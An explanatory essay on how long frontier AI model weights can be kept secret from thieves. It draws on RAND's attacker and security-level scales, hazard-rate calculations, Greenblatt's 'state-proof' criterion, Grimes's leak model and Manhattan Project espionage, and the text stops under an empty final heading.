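# Can frontier AI model weights be kept secret, and for how long?

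## Model weights and the scale used to grade their protection

Model weights are the numbers inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model that encode what it can do. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into lists of numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The program that performs this arithmetic is fairly short, and the difference between a capable model and one that produces gibberish lies almost entirely in the values of the weights.

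Model weights are stored in one or more files that can be copied like any others. The files for a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best models of its time, reach terabytes in size. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them secret and sell the use of the model. Most discussion of how well developers protect secret weights uses terms from one study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation.

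### What a thief gets

Training usually starts from weights with random values. The training software gives the model a piece of text, measures how badly it predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the data or the budget runs out. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights file can run the model without retraining it.

RAND chose to study weights rather than some other part of an AI system because they bring together in one object the computing power, data and algorithmic improvements that went into the model. Its figures are for 2023 models and look modest now. For OpenAI's GPT-4, RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year) and a reported training cost of $78 million. The reported cost for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million.

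A rival who wanted to reproduce the weights would need all of those ingredients. A thief needs only two things.

The first is computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being about three quarters of a word. (RAND also gives this as $0.0065 per word, but evidently meant per thousand words.) At half a cent, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. A thief would also need access to enough chips to hold a model this size in memory, which might stop an amateur but would hardly stop a state or a large company.

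The second is the architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Without it, the file is a long list of numbers with no instructions. But RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights. It contains far less information, many more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also infer it from how the weights are laid out in the file.

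*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the 2024 study, describes stolen weights as "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, train it further and profit from it without doing any research. A company that serves a model from its own computers can log requests, block some of them and close abusers' accounts, but it has no such control over a copy running on someone else's hardware.

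### Why a leak is irreversible

A thief can steal model weights by copying the files, which leaves the originals in place, so the owner may not find out for a long time, if ever.

Discovering the theft does not help much either. A company can change a stolen password and a bank can cancel a stolen card, because these work only as long as the owner's systems accept them. Stolen weights work for whoever has them, and the holder can pass on copies that work just as well. To undo the theft, the developer would have to find and destroy every copy. The developer can train a better model, but the stolen one will still work as before.

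RAND's 2024 study reported that one leading model, and "arguably" a second, had leaked permanently. It cited press reports about Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights leaked online in early 2023, and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. The press described the Mistral model's performance as close to GPT-4's. RAND does not say which of the two cases it considers arguable, though the headline it cites for Mistral puts "leak" in quotation marks.

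Both models are far behind the frontier of late 2026. The leaked copies were never recovered, so if the leaks matter less today, it is because better models have since been released.

### Where the weights go in ordinary work

A developer could protect the file very well by locking it in a vault with no cables. It would then have no product. A model works only while its weights sit in the memory of the machines that compute with them, and customers expect an answer over the internet at any hour. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to guard the weights:

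- Training. Large numbers of chips hold and rewrite the weights throughout the run, and the software saves copies at intervals so that a crash does not waste the work done so far.
- Research on finished models. Staff load the weights to run experiments or to fine-tune them, that is, to train them further for a particular purpose.
- Internal use. Employees put the model to work on the company's own tasks.
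- Public service through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which a customer's software sends text in and gets text back. Customers never touch the file, but the servers that answer them hold it. RAND includes here two services that expose rather more of the model: fine-tuning to a customer's order, and the release of the probabilities behind each output.
- On-premises deployment. A separate organisation runs the model on its own machines, so the secret now also depends on that organisation's guards, networks and staff.

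In a separate list of controls, RAND advises developers to back up their weights regularly and store the backups in secure places. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it increases the number of copies developers must guard.

Many people work around these copies, including researchers, the engineers who keep the servers running, data centre guards, and hardware and software suppliers. Even for a middle grade of protection, RAND recommends that the developer monitor its full supply chain, including the air conditioners. It lists 38 ways an attacker might get the weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover, and defending well against one kind does little to stop the others. A company with otherwise strong security can still lose the weights through one forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

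Most of this work does not require anyone to read out the whole file, which gives the defender an advantage. Researchers can run experiments through a narrow software interface that returns results but never the weights, and much of RAND's advice builds on that.

### The ladder of attackers and defences

RAND grades the protection of model weights by the attacks it is meant to stop. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and existing resources behind a single operation. It defines a matching security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. The quoted verbs in the last column of the table are RAND's.

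| Class of attack | People, time and budget | What the attackers start with | Who might do it | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill; several days; up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1: "can likely thwart" these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person; several weeks; up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: "can likely thwart most" such efforts |
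| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months; up to $1 million. Or an insider with far less skill and money | Major attack infrastructure but no access. The insider has significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: "can likely thwart" syndicates or insiders |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and more; a year; up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: "can likely thwart most" standard operations |
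| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years of work; up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 | The most capable states, for the handful of operations they prize most | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations |

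Resources define each class, and the names in the first column are only examples. Each class also has the capabilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint and use both scales, but they label the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 because they needed a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights. These are techniques that improve models and that a person can remember.

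OC4's $10 million budget understates the attacker's resources because it covers only one operation. It comes to $100,000 per person for a year's work, little more than a salary, and a large AI company could easily outspend it. But the state has already paid for its stock of unpublished software flaws, its listening posts and its trained staff, which it uses against many targets. RAND points out that for attackers of this kind, the extra cost of one more operation is much lower than the full cost of the capability behind it.

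In its press release for the study, RAND (2024) gave an example of how far apart the ends of the scale are. Against the defences of an average technology company, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software on which a model runs, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

OC3 includes both a gang of ten professionals with a million dollars and a single resentful researcher with no budget, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 therefore does not guarantee protection against insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Many people work close to the weights, so a developer at SL2 is trusting its staff a great deal.

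For each level, RAND also sets a benchmark listing the measures it considers the minimum. At SL1 these are mostly ordinary good practice, such as a second proof of identity at login. SL2 confines the weights to servers, with no copies on laptops. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, interfaces that make the weights harder to copy, and two independent layers of security, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the other. SL4 requires four layers, hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, and vetting of investors. SL5 requires eight layers, supervised access for everyone, and a completely isolated network for all weights outside production use.

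Each security level is defined by the attacks a company can withstand, and RAND's list for that level suggests measures for reaching it. RAND drew the lists from interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed far more about the lower levels than the upper ones, and offers them as guidance rather than as a complete standard. A company could implement every measure listed for SL4 and still have its weights stolen in an OC4 operation, or it could reach the same protection by another route. A claim that a laboratory "is at SL3" may therefore refer to either the measures it has implemented or the protection it has achieved.

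RAND does not promise absolute protection at any level, and Sella Nevo, one of the study's authors, said in RAND's press release that security "is never perfect". RAND's wording weakens from "can likely thwart" to what a defender "could plausibly" claim at the top level, and it gives no probability or period of time for any level. This matters most at SL4, because RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than 100 operations of the OC4 class in a year. A defence could stop nine out of ten of these, which would satisfy the word "most" in the SL4 definition, and still lose the weights to the tenth.

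On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it could not verify the report.

Two classes of attacker, both state-run, rank above that level. Can a developer keep its weights secret indefinitely from everyone, including them? If not, what should it aim for?

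## Absolute, relative and time-limited secrecy defined

A laboratory has absolute secrecy for its weights if no attacker could ever get them, whatever the attacker's resources and however long the attacker keeps trying. A laboratory claims relative secrecy if it names the attackers it expects to stop, and time-limited secrecy if it states how long it expects to stop them.

### Relative security

The more familiar kind of relative security is security against a particular attacker. Weights are secure relative to a criminal gang if a gang with a given size, budget and level of access would probably fail to steal them. RAND defines its security levels this way, with one class of attack for each level.

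Weights are relatively secure in a second sense if stealing them would cost the attacker more than getting the same capability another way, such as by training a similar model. The cost of theft includes failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $10 million, the budget of an OC4 operation, and succeeds one time in twenty. The thief would need twenty attempts on average, at a total cost of $200 million. That is well above the $78 million reported for training GPT-4, so training an equivalent model would have been cheaper than stealing it. But if a model costs $1 billion to reproduce, theft would be cheaper even with the same defences.

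The comparison can change even when the defences stay the same. A state that already has hackers and listening posts might pay only $1 million extra per attempt, and at $20 million GPT-4 would be worth stealing too. A country that cannot get enough chips cannot recreate the model at any price. Recreating a model also gets cheaper over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the full cost of recreating the billion-dollar model fell at that rate, it would drop below $200 million after about 19 months.

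A model can be secure in either sense without the other. A hobbyist might easily steal an old model from a badly guarded server, but would have no reason to if there were an equally good open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download for free). A laboratory at SL3 might keep out every criminal gang, but a state might still steal its billion-dollar model for a fiftieth of that amount.

### Time-limited security

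Time-limited security is a stated probability that no theft occurs within a stated period, such as 90 per cent over eighteen months. That example covers all attackers combined, because it does not specify any. RAND's SL3 specifies the attackers but not the period. A laboratory can therefore set a limit on the attackers, on the period, or on both ("90 per cent against OC4 operations over eighteen months"). If it sets neither, the standard is absolute secrecy.

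The period in a target is how long the laboratory aims to keep the weights secret. It may differ from the required secrecy period, which is how long they must stay secret for the protection to achieve its purpose. If the target is two years and the required period is three, a laboratory could meet its target and still lose the weights before the required period ends.

### Older ideas of limited secrecy

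Cryptographers have long distinguished absolute guarantees of secrecy from practical ones. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if an enemy who intercepts a coded message learns nothing about its contents, even with unlimited time and staff. To that enemy, each possible message is as probable after the interception as it was before.

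Shannon showed that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. To encrypt a two-terabyte file of weights this way, a laboratory would need a random two-terabyte key, and would have to keep that key secret too. The guarantee covers only the encrypted file, so it doesn't protect weights that a chip has decrypted to compute with, or protect against an engineer who can get at the key. A laboratory could therefore encrypt its weights with perfect secrecy in Shannon's sense and still be far from absolute secrecy.

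Shannon's weaker notion, practical secrecy, is closer to what a laboratory could hope for. He measured it by the average work, in man-hours for example, that an enemy needs to find the key. A good system requires enough work to prevent a solution, or "to delay it to such an extent that the information is then obsolete". This is close to time-limited security, but it doesn't include a probability.

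Modern textbooks use the term computational security. Stinson's *Cryptography* (1995) suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some number N of operations. How long N operations take depends on the attacker's computers. Shannon's example was a cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, which has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. A machine trying a million keys a second would take about six trillion years on average to find the right one. (Shannon's own answer was three trillion, because he used half the true number of keys.) A machine a trillion times faster would take about six years.

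A codebreaker can usually solve this cipher by hand, though, by counting how often each letter appears instead of trying every key. The definition therefore refers to the best algorithm, and Shannon insisted that a designer must be sure no method will break the system easily. A laboratory has the same problem with its weights, and the easiest way to get them may not involve codebreaking. NIST, the American standards institute, notes in its *Recommendation for Key Management* (fifth revision, 2020) that breaking into a system to get a key may take less time and money than attacking good cryptography.

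The same NIST guidance gives every cryptographic key a planned lifetime, or cryptoperiod, during which its legitimate users may use it. NIST recommends a maximum of about one to three years for private keys for signing electronic documents. It says the length should depend on factors including staff turnover, the number of copies of the key, the attackers' resources and how long the data will need protection, all of which apply to model weights too.

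A cryptoperiod is a schedule for replacing keys. NIST generally recommends shorter cryptoperiods for more sensitive information, so that each stolen key does less damage. Stolen model weights, however, keep working after the developer replaces them. A two-year cryptoperiod also does not mean that the key has any particular chance of staying secret for two years.

Safe makers state their protection in minutes. Under UL 687, a standard from the American testing company UL, a safe rated TL-30 has a door that withstood thirty minutes of attack with drills, grinders, pry bars and similar tools. The testers count only the time the tools are working on the safe. The rating therefore specifies the attacker's tools and working time, not how long the safe will stay secure after it is installed. The delay helps only if a guard or the police arrive before the burglar finishes.

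Limiting how fast data can leave a building, as RAND recommends at SL4, offers a similar delay. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy out two terabytes, which is useful if somebody notices the theft in that time.

Governments also put dates on secrets. President Obama's Executive Order 13526 (2009) required officials to set a date or event for declassification whenever they classified information. Under the order, most records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, with exceptions for information such as the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. A declassification date is an official guess at the required secrecy period, after which staff can stop guarding a document. It does not indicate whether a spy will have read the document by then.

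### Survival under a constant risk

To compare protection over different periods, it helps to use a hazard rate: the chance of theft per unit of time, given that no theft has happened yet. If the hazard rate h is constant, the probability S(t) that the weights are still secret after time t is

S(t) = exp(−ht).

If the time t is divided into n short intervals, the chance of theft in each is about ht/n. The weights therefore stay secret through all of them with probability (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the intervals get shorter. With h at 0.1 per year, the weights have a 90 per cent chance of still being secret after one year and a 37 per cent chance after ten. The probability falls to half after ln 2/h, or 6.9 years, which is the half-life of the secret.

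Any constant hazard h above zero rules out absolute secrecy, because S(t) approaches zero as t grows. At h = 0.001 the half-life is 693 years, which should be long enough for any laboratory.

Hazard rates from independent attackers add. If each of three states poses a hazard of 0.05 per year, the laboratory faces a combined hazard of 0.15 per year. A secrecy target that covers one attacker is therefore easier to meet than one that covers every attacker, if the probability and period are the same.

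### Greenblatt's two-year criterion

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has given one of the few definitions with all the numbers needed for this arithmetic. He calls security "state-proof" if a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. By top priority he means one of China's three highest-priority cyber attacks in a given year, which he equates with RAND's OC5. He considers the standard roughly equivalent to SL5. At least one critic with a security background thinks no laboratory could meet it.

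On the assumption of a constant hazard rate, the two ends of his range work out as follows.

| Chance that the effort fails over two years | Hazard rate per year | Yearly chance of theft | Half-life | Chance the weights are still secret after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.112 | 10.6% | 6.2 years | 33% |
| 90% | 0.053 | 5.1% | 13.2 years | 59% |

In the first row, 80 per cent survival over two years gives a one-year survival probability of 89.4 per cent (the square root of 0.8), and so a 10.6 per cent chance of theft each year. Ten years is five two-year periods, so the ten-year survival probability is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 33 per cent.

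At the lower end of the range, the weights would more likely than not be stolen within seven years of sustained effort, which is less durable protection than "state-proof" suggests. That may still be acceptable if the weights need to stay secret for only two years.

The criterion also applies only to a single effort against a single laboratory, so a thief who would be satisfied with any frontier model has much better odds than it implies. If China aimed each of its top three operations at a different AI laboratory, and each laboratory met the 80 per cent standard, the chance that all three would still have their secrets after two years would be 51 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would be 73 per cent.

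### When the risk is not constant

Greenblatt's definition sets the survival probability only at two years. The ten-year figures depend entirely on assuming a constant hazard rate, which is often a bad assumption. An OC5 operation can take years, and its early stages may be spent recruiting people and studying the target, with almost no chance of theft until that work is complete. In that case, the hazard rises over time. It would also rise if the weights were copied to more machines, or if attackers' tools improved faster than the defences. It would fall if the laboratory kept fixing weaknesses, or if newer models made this one less worth stealing. A newly discovered flaw in widely used software could raise it sharply for a few weeks.

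These differences greatly affect the long-term figures. In the 80 per cent version, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in a straight line, survival at two years is still 80 per cent, but at ten years it is 0.4 per cent instead of 33. If the hazard instead halves every two years, ten-year survival is 65 per cent. Someone who knew only the two-year figure could not tell these laboratories apart.

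A laboratory may also be unsure what its hazard rate is. Suppose it thinks its defences are equally likely to be good, with a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. The average for the first year is 16 per cent. Applying that rate to every year gives a 17 per cent chance that the weights go unstolen for ten years. The correct figure is 42 per cent, because good defences would probably last the decade and bad ones almost certainly would not. The longer the weights go unstolen, the more confident the laboratory can be that its defences are good, provided it can detect a theft.

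### How single attempts add up

Estimates of security often concern a single attack, but the chance of theft over a year can be much higher. If attackers make ten independent attempts a year and each has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of theft each year is about 40 per cent.

If a defence stops 95 per cent of attempts and faces one attempt a year, the weights have a half-life of 13.5 years, about the upper end of Greenblatt's range. With ten attempts a year the half-life is 16 months, and with 100 it is seven weeks. RAND says a leading state can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. No state would aim all of these at one laboratory, but several states might each aim a few. To reach even the lower end of Greenblatt's range against ten attempts a year, the laboratory would have to limit each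 attempt's chance of success to 1.1 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If all ten depend on the same suspected flaw and the flaw does not exist, they all fail, and the yearly chance of theft could be closer to 5 per cent than 40. But attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

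RAND scores the feasibility of each attack method from 1 to 5, but these scores would be a poor source for the 5 per cent. Each score is for a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many attempts. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences, and counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. A high score for bribery therefore does not mean that a bribe would probably get the weights out of a frontier laboratory.

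RAND's security levels do not specify a period of secrecy. The durations in its scale of attackers cannot be used as one, because they measure how long attackers work on a single operation.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a later attempt to turn the top level into a standard, leaves the same gap. It is a first draft for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories. Its threat model repeats RAND's description of an OC5 attacker and gives no probability or period of protection. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. These are target dates for putting protection in place, and they don't specify how long it should keep the weights secret.

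### A theft that nobody notices

All these definitions depend on whether a theft has happened, which the laboratory may not know. RAND says most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

So a target has to count a theft from the moment the thief gets the weights, whether or not anyone finds out. If thefts counted only from discovery, a laboratory could improve its results by monitoring less.

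This also makes the absence of alarms weaker evidence that the weights are still secret. Suppose a laboratory faces a 20 per cent chance of theft over two years and would detect 30 per cent of thefts in that time. There is then an 80 per cent chance of no theft, a 14 per cent chance of an undetected theft and a 6 per cent chance of a detected one. If two years pass without an alarm, the probability that the weights have been stolen falls only from 20 per cent to 14/94, or about 15 per cent.

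Regulators and investors who want to know whether a laboratory is meeting its target can learn little from the absence of known thefts. They would need evidence about the defences, such as the results of tests by skilled attackers hired for the purpose. The laboratory has the same difficulty judging its own hazard rate.

### A thief with an encrypted copy

A thief who copies an encrypted backup of the weights but does not have the key cannot run the model. The definition of model weights is based on what their holder can do with them, so by that definition the theft is complete only when the thief can read the weights.

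The first stage still does harm. Before the theft, the attacker had to get terabytes of data out of the building. Now the attacker needs only the key, which is 32 bytes long for the strongest common version of the standard cipher AES, short enough for an employee to write on a slip of paper. Limiting the rate at which data can leave no longer protects this copy, and the hazard rate has jumped even though the weights are still technically secret.

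The usual remedy is to protect the data again under a new key, which NIST advises may be necessary when data must stay secret for longer than the old key's cryptoperiod. The laboratory can do this for its own copies, but the thief's copy still opens with the old key. If the laboratory destroys every copy of that key, the thief has to break the cipher, which is much harder. NIST warns, however, that deleting a key may not erase it completely. If nobody notices the theft, the laboratory will destroy the old key only if it does so routinely.

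A laboratory can also meet its target despite losing control of the encrypted file before the period ends. Suppose the thief takes the file in month 23 of a two-year target and gets the key in month 25. By Greenblatt's criterion, the attack failed because the weights stayed secret for the full two years. If the weights have to stay secret for longer, the encryption must remain unbroken and the key secret for all of that time, since a thief with a copy can wait for better codebreaking. A laboratory could address this by adding a second limit to its target, on the chance that anyone obtains an encrypted copy.

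### The five parts of a security target

A complete security target specifies the asset, the attacker, the probability, the period and the cost. If any of these is missing, two people can agree on the target but disagree about whether a laboratory has met it.

The definition of the asset should be more specific than "the weights": it should identify the model and cover every copy, including backups, along with the keys. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to also protect a laboratory's research and its models' inputs and outputs. In their draft, even the building's construction rules depend on whether the laboratory is worried only about theft of the weights and keys or also about sabotage and the loss of algorithmic insights.

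The target should specify how many attempts the attacker gets, or that the probability covers all attempts in the period. The probability and the period should be given together, since 90 per cent over a month is very different from 90 per cent over a decade. The target should also specify when the period starts. Training creates files worth stealing before the model is released, so a period that begins at release would leave the weights uncovered for months.

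Cost here means what the defender gives up, in money and in slower work. Without a limit on cost, a laboratory could meet any secrecy target by deleting the weights. Some costs have little to do with the security budget. Thiergart and colleagues propose that laboratories use encrypted physical media for any large transfer between their most secure sites, and admit that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A laboratory that accepted their draft without noticing this could commit itself to changing how it builds models.

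The last column of the table below is an invented example of a complete target. Its numbers are only there to show the form.

| Part | RAND's SL4 | Greenblatt's criterion | A complete target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Model weights | Model weights | All readable copies of one named model's weights, and the keys to all encrypted copies |
| Attacker | Standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | One top-priority Chinese effort (OC5) | All OC4 operations in the period, up to ten a year |
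| Probability | "Likely" to thwart "most" | 80 to 90% | 90% that no attempt succeeds |
| Period | None | Two years | Eighteen months from the first saved copy of the weights |
| Cost | None stated, though the recommended measures imply one | None | Up to 5% of the training budget and a 10% delay to research |

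## Whether a secret shared by many people can last

Every complete security target includes a probability, and a familiar argument implies that for a secret known to many people the probability must be low. It runs as follows:

1. Each person who knows the secret has some chance each year of disclosing it, on purpose or by accident.
2. These chances are roughly independent, so whether one person talks has little to do with whether another does.
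3. One disclosure is enough to end the secret.
4. Many people know it.
5. Therefore the secret will almost certainly come out, given enough time.

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attacks, with people in place of attempts. If each of N people has a small chance p of disclosing the secret in a year, the hazard rate is about pN. With 5,000 people and a yearly chance of one in 10,000 each, the hazard rate is 0.5 per year and the secret has a half-life of about 17 months.

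The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is of little use without numbers, because "given enough time" could mean one year or a thousand. To estimate how long the secret will last, we need to know how large p is and which people to count in N.

### Grimes's estimate

David Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure p. He wanted to show that if the Moon landings had been a hoax, for example, someone would have talked by now. His formula for the chance L that a secret has come out by time t is

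L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

Here (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that nobody talks in a given year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that somebody does. Grimes uses that chance as the hazard rate. To find p, he took three real secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had an even chance of being exposed by the time t when it came out, which gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2/t)^(1/N).

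| Secret | People (N) | Years until exposure (t) | p, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

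The calculations are correct. For PRISM, ln 2/6 is 0.1155, and the 30,000th root of 0.8845 is 0.99999591, so p is about 4 in a million. Grimes used this rate, his lowest, for his main results to give the conspirators every advantage. The next table shows the results of his formula for secrets with 1,000 and 10,000 keepers, at his lowest and highest rates.

| People who know | p | Out within two years | Out within ten years | Half-life |
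|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.09 in a million | 0.8% | 4% | 170 years |
| 10,000 | 4.09 in a million | 8% | 33% | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 245 in a million | 35% | 89% | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 245 in a million | 84% | more than 99.9% | 9 months |

At the lower rate, 1,000 people could probably keep a secret for longer than any of them would live. Grimes nevertheless concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable". He sets the limit at a 5 per cent chance of exposure, which 1,000 people reach after about twelve and a half years, but a laboratory might be very happy with that level of risk.

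The paper also covered secrets whose keepers gradually die, and there the mathematics was wrong. Grimes multiplied the elapsed time by the hazard at the end of the period, as though that hazard had applied throughout. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, this gave a chance of exposure that climbed to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible unless the public can forget what it has learned. A reader, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out the error on the journal's website three days after publication. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) followed on 1 March. It adds up the hazard over the whole period:

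L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds),

where h(s) is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for the number of people alive at time s. The correction doesn't affect results for a constant number of people, which include both tables above.

The corrected version still has a smaller problem. Grimes uses a yearly probability as a hazard rate, which caps the hazard at 1. By his formula, a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a year. The cap hardly matters at the lower rate. At the higher rate, a secret shared by 10,000 people has a half-life of about nine months by his formula, but about three months if the hazard is the simple sum pN.

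The estimate of p is much less reliable than the formula. Grimes did not know how many people were aware of each secret, so he used whole workforces. For PRISM, he used the NSA's total staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 people knew about the programme, p would be 30 times higher. Grimes says his figures are lower bounds for this reason. The staff total presumably leaves out contractors such as Edward Snowden, who exposed PRISM.

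There are also only three cases. In the thread that nmrqip started, another reader objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when one had a rate more than 50 times higher than the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. But each case supplies only one waiting time, and even if N is known exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a hazard rate estimated from one waiting time spans a factor of about 150. The "4 in a million" is best treated as a rough floor for one kind of disclosure.

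### Whistle-blowers and buyers

In all three of Grimes's cases, an insider objected to what was going on and told the outside world. His model covers only what he calls intrinsic failure, meaning deliberate or accidental leaks by the people involved. It leaves out attempts by outsiders to get the secret. That is a reasonable simplification for a faked Moon landing, but such attempts are most of the problem for model weights.

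The chance that someone blows the whistle depends largely on how wrong they think the secret is. Some employees of an AI company may believe that everyone should have the weights, but most have no moral reason to publish them. The chance that someone sells the weights depends on what a buyer offers and how many people the buyer approaches. Suppose a state approaches 20 of the 1,000 people with access each year, and one in a hundred accepts. The chance that at least one person accepts is then 18 per cent a year, compared with 0.4 per cent at Grimes's lower rate. These figures are invented, but the PRISM and Tuskegee cases cannot show whether the true ones are similar.

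Approaching people also costs little. The essay series *Situational Awareness* reports, citing its author's friends, that the Chinese company ByteDance emailed basically everyone who wrote Google's paper on its Gemini model, offering them senior jobs. Such recruitment is ordinary and legal. The essay suggests that a Chinese laboratory could also offer someone $100 million for what they know, which it could afford if the alternative were a training run costing several times as much.

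Punishment may do little to offset such offers. *Can Technology Prevent Leaks* (2015), an essay by an American law professor, calls the expected penalty for leaking "vanishingly small" and, in many cases, too small to deter. The essay concerns leaks of government secrets, and courts punish spying for a foreign state much more harshly than leaking. But a spy who expects not to be caught has little reason to fear a long sentence.

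A buyer also undermines the assumption that people leak independently. Shared reasons for leaking, such as anger about a round of redundancies, lower the chance of at least one leak for the same average p, just as a shared flaw does for repeated attacks. But a buyer such as an intelligence service looks for employees with debts, a grievance or a relative in a country where it has leverage, which raises p for the people who were already most likely to leak.

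### The Manhattan Project

Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reports that the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb had 125,310 active employees at its peak in 1944. Many people left and were replaced, so he estimates that about 485,000 had worked on it by August 1945. The larger number is the relevant one for a secret that people carry in their heads, because those who left still knew what they had learned.

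However, the vast majority of the workers had no idea what the project was for, and only officials and top scientists did, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*. One worker at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recalled asking at his job interview what he would be working on and hearing only that it was secret. The people who designed the bomb worked at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which employed a couple of thousand people at most, by Wellerstein's reading of the records.

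At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. According to *Spies*, a page on the laboratory's history, he gave a courier named Harry Gold sketches of Fat Man, the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, separately told Soviet intelligence about implosion. David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer also passed secrets. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers Fuchs's information almost certainly the most useful, because he had played a major part in developing the implosion bomb.

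This gives a very different p from Grimes's. Two thousand people over two and a half years makes 5,000 person-years. At Grimes's lowest figure, 4 in a million, the expected number of leakers would be 0.02. Four spies is a rate of 8 in 10,000, about 200 times that figure and three times his highest. Wellerstein's graph counts contractors' employees, so it may omit soldiers stationed at the site, but even if the true headcount was double, the rate would still be about 100 times Grimes's lowest figure. Fuchs doesn't really fit the model, because he was already spying for the Soviet Union when he arrived rather than turning once inside. The Nuclear Museum says MI5, the British security service, had only one day to review his case because the project was urgent.

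Security officers at wartime Los Alamos tapped telephones and read letters, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they did not catch a single spy there. Fuchs kept his cover for nine years. The first clue to him came in 1949, when American codebreakers deciphered a wartime Soviet cable, according to The New York Review of Books. The FBI learned about Seborer from an informant in 1955, after he had moved to the Soviet Union, and the story stayed in classified files until two historians found it. They disclosed it in September 2019, according to *Oscar Seborer*, a paper from the laboratory.

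The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from the public and its wartime enemies until it used the bomb, but it lost the design to the Soviet Union, which would become its main rival. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and historians usually estimate that espionage saved it one to two years. In 1946, before the Soviet test, the project's security would have seemed a great success.

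### Ultra and the Snowden disclosures

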